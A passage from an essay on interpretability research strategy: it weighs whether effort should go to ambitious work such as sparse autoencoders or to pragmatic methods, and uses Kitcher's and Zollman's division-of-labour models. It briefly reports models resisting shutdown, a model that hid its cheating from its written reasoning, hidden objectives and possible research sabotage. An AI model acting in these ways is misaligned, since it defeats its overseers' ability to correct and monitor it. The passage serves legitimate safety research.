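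The two-week limit also applies to a single approach, not to a research programme. The team is happy to try one approach after another on the same problem, and it does not say how many should fail before it stops.

The team's main recommendation is for researchers who are now deciding what to work on. It claims that the next researcher will probably do more good with pragmatic work, but not that everyone should stop ambitious work. Whether this is right depends on how many people already do each kind, which the team finds hard to tell. Its impression is that most of the field prefers curiosity-driven science, but it does not know how many of those people are really trying to reverse-engineer models. If enough people follow the recommendation, the next researcher should do the opposite.

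### Nanda's and Hendrycks's doubts about full understanding

Nanda explained his change of mind in a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin on the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He thought it had been right to find out how far the ambitious aim could go, but said it "just hasn't worked out very well". In the summary published with the interview, Wiblin calls that aim "probably dead", which is blunter than Nanda's wording. Nanda said he had once seen a low chance that interpretability would matter enormously, and now saw a high chance that it would matter a moderate amount.

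This does not necessarily make the field less valuable. In an invented example, a 5% chance of a benefit of 100 has the same expected value as a 50% chance of a benefit of 10. Nanda asked listeners not to conclude that the field should shrink massively, and he was unsure whether joining it was worth much less than he had thought a few years earlier. But he suspected that interpretability attracts too large a share of new safety researchers, because its puzzles are appealing and it has better teaching materials than newer areas.

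Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher and long-standing sceptic of mechanistic interpretability, wanted to move more effort away from it. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) compared large models to the weather and the brain, whose behaviour comes from countless weak interactions. Meteorologists do not forecast rain by following every molecule. A modern model's weights fill terabytes, and they thought it unlikely that anyone could reduce them to an explanation short enough to grasp. Any such explanation, they argued, would leave out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

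This is a good argument against a short explanation of an entire model, but a weaker one against an explanation of one behaviour, such as the toxic persona that OpenAI found behind emergent misalignment. In his interview with Wiblin, Nanda answered a similar objection by noting that cells are tiny compared with bodies, yet chemotherapy works by targeting cells that divide quickly. He no longer trusted himself to predict which level of detail would be useful, so he wanted the field to study several.

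Hendrycks and Hiscott also listed a decade of methods that had raised hopes and then disappointed, most recently SAEs. Saliency maps, for instance, highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a model's decision. In 2020, researchers reported that setting layers of the model to random values barely changed the maps, so the maps could not have shown much about what the model had learned. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that handled one task, and those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott called the returns "roughly nonexistent" and wanted the field to get fewer resources, but did not want all of the work to stop.

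When several different methods fail, that is stronger evidence against their shared goal than against any one method. But "roughly nonexistent" was too strong even in May 2025, because two months earlier three teams had found a hidden objective with the help of SAEs. Hendrycks and Hiscott preferred representation engineering, a method Hendrycks has used in his own research, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons. Its simplest tools resemble the contrastive vectors that Anthropic used on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evidence already supported their advice for steering, at least, because a difference in means had beaten SAEs in the benchmark by Wu and colleagues.

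### Arguments for continuing ambitious work

One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that people can rarely predict how a major breakthrough will be useful. Newton and Darwin, for example, could not have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had worked out the theories. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller steps. The post concedes that undirected research might produce more of the biggest discoveries, and that part of the field should do it. It adds that identifying great ideas is harder than persevering with them.

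The commenter's objection is a better defence of curiosity in general than of SAEs. Newton and Darwin did not need hundreds of colleagues or a large computing budget. Researchers also gave SAEs a purpose early on. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues hoped that a list of a model's features would help rule out deliberate deception. It is reasonable to ask whether a method is approaching a goal its own supporters chose.

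A second argument comes from *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, which objects to baselines that do not have to explain anything. It advises researchers to commit either to understanding or to improving a measured result. It gives the natural language autoencoder as an example of a method that may fail at both, because nobody can trace a description to a particular part of the activation and the description may be false.

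Google DeepMind's team had already answered the charge that proxy tasks leave no room for understanding. It asks researchers who propose a method to beat baselines, but it asks those who claim to understand something mainly for a prediction that could have failed. For example, if a model's refusals depend on a single direction, removing that direction should make the model answer harmful requests. The auditing game also tests understanding. This does not address the worry of someone who wants understanding for its own sake, because the team counts a finding about a model as a contribution only if it matters for safety.

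Another reason to continue is that simple methods may fail on later models. When Nanda's team investigated Gemini resisting shutdown, a clearer instruction was enough to stop it. But according to a footnote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, another organisation, Palisade, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with that instruction. Reading a model's reasoning is also less dependable than it looks. In the interview with Wiblin, Nanda described an OpenAI experiment in which a model trained to keep signs of cheating out of its written reasoning still cheated but stopped writing about it.

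These are good reasons to study what happens inside models, but not to prefer SAEs, because probes also use a model's activations and take much less compute to train. An SAE trained on today's model may also need replacing when the next model is released.

### Leo Gao's defence

Leo Gao of OpenAI, writing for himself, published a fuller defence, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, four days after Google DeepMind's post. He compared current methods to debugging a program by making it print a few values each time it runs, which gives the programmer one small and possibly misleading clue per run. A proper debugger shows what is happening inside the program, so the programmer notices several wrong assumptions at once. Gao thought that fully understanding neural networks would help in the same way with questions such as whether a model is secretly scheming. He also expected AGI (artificial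 general intelligence, or AI with roughly human abilities in all areas) to look very different from current models. People who know why a safety method works have a better chance of noticing when it is about to stop working.

Gao agreed that the field needs measurable progress, but thought it already had good measures. In one test, researchers write explanations of when each feature is active, use them to simulate the activations, and put the simulated activations into the model. If the explanations are complete, the model should work as well as before. He reported that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest tests anyone can devise, so researchers have to use weaker ones. The zero scores show how far away full understanding is, and to Gao they also showed that a lack of good tests was not holding the field back.

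His main evidence of progress came from small models that his team trained so that few of their parts interact. In 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between words, to explain one simple behaviour. Gao's team explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen much smaller components. He acknowledged that the comparison is imperfect, because his team built new models that were easier to understand, while the earlier researchers explained an existing one.

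Gao was excited mostly by directions outside standard SAE research, such as his sparse models, weight decomposition and mathematical theories of learning. He mentioned SAEs mainly in variants designed to simplify computations as well as activations. Someone could therefore accept his whole argument and still move researchers from ordinary SAEs to other methods.

In the comments, one reader argued that full understanding is impossible because a person cannot hold all the detail in a model. The reader added that being certain of the answer to even one question would require proof that nothing hidden elsewhere in the model could overturn it. If Gao would settle for a good but uncertain answer, the reader did not see what made his approach ambitious rather than pragmatic. The reader still wanted most of the ambitious projects to continue. Another commenter suggested that a project is promising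 if it could lead somewhere "given 10 years of effort", perhaps with a lot of help from AI. That sets a definite period, but a funder who expects AGI within five years will not want to wait that long.

### Kitcher's division of labour

Almost everyone in this debate wants some of the field, but not all of it, to do ambitious work. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990) studied how a community should divide its members between a stronger approach and a weaker one. He imagined that in 1787 the evidence slightly favoured the phlogiston theory of burning, until an experiment by Lavoisier at noon one day tipped the balance slightly towards his new chemistry. If every chemist always followed the evidence, all of them would have changed sides at once. Each would have been rational, but Kitcher thought the community would have been badly run, because it would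 have staked everything on a tiny difference in the evidence.

In Kitcher's main example, chemists want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray photographs or guess with the help of toy models. Each chemist has a better chance with X-rays, so they all use them and "are still working on the problem". The hundredth chemist on X-rays adds very little and could do more by trying the models.

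Laudan distinguished between accepting a theory and pursuing it. Kitcher pointed out that someone who wants true beliefs for herself should normally pursue the theory she accepts, since work on a false theory is likely to produce more falsehoods. Pursuing the weaker theory begins to look rational only when she considers what everyone else is doing.

An illustration with invented numbers shows how the calculation works. Suppose 100 researchers can work on two programmes, of which at most one can succeed. The weaker programme has at best a 20% chance and the stronger one at best a 60% chance. If a researchers work on the weaker programme and b on the stronger, the total chance of success is:

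0.2(1 − e^(−a/30)) + 0.6(1 − e^(−b/30)), with a + b = 100

The number 30 determines how quickly the benefit of adding researchers shrinks. The first 30 researchers bring a programme to 63% of its maximum chance of success, 60 bring it to 86%, and 90 bring it to 95%. If everyone works on the stronger programme, the total chance of success is 0.58, and the last few people add almost nothing to it.

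The best split is the one at which an extra researcher would add the same amount to either programme:

0.2e^(−a/30) = 0.6e^(−b/30), so b − a = 30 ln 3 ≈ 33

About 34 researchers should therefore work on the weaker programme and 66 on the stronger, which raises the total chance to 0.67. The first few researchers moved to the weaker programme add the most, and moving only ten raises the chance from 0.58 to 0.63, more than half of the possible gain.

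### What a deadline changes

If powerful AI arrives soon, researchers will have less time to make either programme work. Kitcher's model does not include this, because he assumed that the ratio between the two programmes' chances of success is the same over any period. A simple way to add it is to treat half the time as half the effort, so that a programme with half the time needs 60 researchers to get as far as 30 would have got in the full time.

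| Time available | Best number on the weaker programme | Chance with the best split | Chance with everyone on the stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 34 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Half | 17 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| A quarter | 0 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

When less time is available, there is less reason to move researchers to the weaker programme, because even the hundredth researcher on the stronger one still has useful work to do. The weaker programme should get nobody if the time available falls below about a third of the original period, and about 42 people if it doubles. Two funders who agree on each programme's prospects can therefore disagree about how to divide the researchers only because they expect AGI at different times.

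Nobody knows the real deadline, and planning for an average one is a mistake. Suppose researchers are equally likely to have the full time or only a quarter of it, and cannot change programmes later. The best number to put on the weaker programme is then about 25. This is more than 17, the midpoint between the best numbers for the two cases (34 with the full time and zero with a quarter of it), because moving 25 people slows the stronger programme fairly little if time is short but adds a lot if it isn't.

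If researchers can change programmes freely, they can postpone work on the weaker one. Everyone could work on the stronger programme for the first third of the full period and then divide equally between the two. In this model, that plan gives the best chance of success whenever the deadline arrives. A funder could use the same reasoning to pause SAE research now and return to it if simpler methods fail.

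Real researchers cannot switch between programmes so easily. They forget skills, stop maintaining software and take other jobs. Some discoveries also depend on earlier ones, so adding more people later may not make up for lost time. This is a reason to keep a small group on the weaker programme from the start, even if most of its work can wait.

AI may also reduce the effect of a short deadline by doing some of the research. If AI doubles each researcher's output, the same work takes half the time. Nanda said in the interview with Wiblin that interpretability might benefit more than many fields, because it needs relatively little computing power, which he expected to become the bottleneck. His example was an SAE, which researchers train once and can then use many times with little computation. But he warned that a misaligned AI might sabotage the research, especially where people have no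 objective way to check the results.

### Keeping a minority at work

Kitcher imagined a "philosopher-monarch" who could assign scientists to theories. Real fields have no such ruler, so a minority programme survives only if some people choose to stay with it. In the formal model in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman, 2009), a community can keep its division of labour if its members see only some of each other's results or start with extreme beliefs. If both are true, the division never ends and the scientists fail to settle on the truth.

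Sharing results can do harm. Suppose an old method is known to work 50% of the time and a new one actually works 60% of the time. In ten trials, the new method has about a one in six chance of working four times or fewer, which would make it look worse than the old one. If every laboratory sees those ten trials and abandons the new method, nobody collects the results that would correct the mistake. A laboratory that hasn't seen the trials, or is too stubborn to believe them, will continue testing and may discover that the new method is better.

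The aim is therefore transient diversity, which *Theory-choice, transient diversity and the efficiency of scientific inquiry* describes as exploring rival theories in parallel for long enough that a community can identify the best one and agree on it. Scientists should eventually leave a theory that loses out, but they should not all leave too early. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* adds that inertia can help a group in the same way, so a laboratory that is slow to drop SAEs may be useful to the field even if it is slow for bad reasons.

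Interpretability researchers mostly publish quickly and read each other's work, so limited information will not preserve much diversity of methods, though strong beliefs might. For example, Amodei's optimism about a complete scan of a model could keep people on a project that a more cautious funder would close. In Zollman's model this can benefit everyone, provided the optimists still learn from other people's results. Anthropic seems to have done so, since it published methods that work without SAEs while it was still using SAEs.

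These results call for some caution, because *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) challenges the claim that scientists do better with fewer connections. The benefit depends heavily on the model's settings. The broader finding that temporary diversity helps holds up better across different models. Diversity also slows communities down. In an earlier simulation, Zollman (2007) found that more reliable communities took longer to reach the right answer. A field that expects AGI soon may have to accept a higher risk of dropping a good method to decide sooner.

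### Where the calculation misleads

The worked example assumes that the two programmes cannot both succeed. Kitcher made the same assumption to simplify the algebra and said that his general conclusions did not depend on it, but the figures in the example do. If the two programmes succeed or fail independently, the best number of people to put on the weaker one falls from 34 to 23, and splitting people between the programmes raises the total chance of success only from 0.58 to 0.60. If the weaker programme can work only where the stronger one can work too, it should get nobody, because it offers no protection if the stronger one fails.

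Methods that share assumptions offer little protection against one another's failure. SAEs, linear probes and contrastive vectors all depend on models representing concepts as directions, and all three might fail on a model whose plans were hidden in some other form. Gao's sparse models and weight decomposition may offer better protection because they approach a model differently. A funder who wants to protect the field against the failure of simple methods should prefer the programme least likely to fail for the same reasons, which may not be SAEs.

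The example also treats each researcher as helping only one programme, but shared tools can help several. An attribution graph made with SAE-like latents helped Anthropic check a natural language autoencoder's output about the rigged calculation, and Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 lets outside researchers use SAEs without training their own. A few people who maintain such tools can therefore be worth more than the example implies, while someone who develops yet another SAE design may be worth less.

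Nobody knows the real chances of success either, but the answer is less sensitive to them than one might expect. Each time the weaker programme's chance halves, its best share falls by only about ten researchers, for example from 23 at a 10% chance to 13 at 5%. But the people in this debate disagree about which programme is weaker. Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon have also criticised Kitcher's model and a related one by Michael Strevens. According to Weisberg's project page, *Division of Cognitive Labor*, slightly weakening two of the key assumptions changes how the models behave.

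The best split depends more on how each programme's chance of success grows as researchers join than on the exact chances. In the worked example, the first person on a programme contributes the most. Kitcher also considered programmes that achieve little until they reach a critical mass. Suppose each programme makes slow progress at first and needs all 100 researchers to reach its best chance. By his formula for this case, the chance of success is 60% if everyone works on the stronger programme, but only 49% with the earlier split of 34 and 66. SAE research may be closer to this case, at least for a team that has to build its own tools, because training and labelling an SAE for a large model takes a lot of work before anyone can use it.

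If small teams achieve little, each laboratory should concentrate on one approach, and the field's diversity has to come from laboratories choosing different approaches. A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* welcomed such a division between OpenAI and Google DeepMind, provided both continued to publish. A laboratory choosing its approach therefore needs to know what the others are doing, including their unpublished work.
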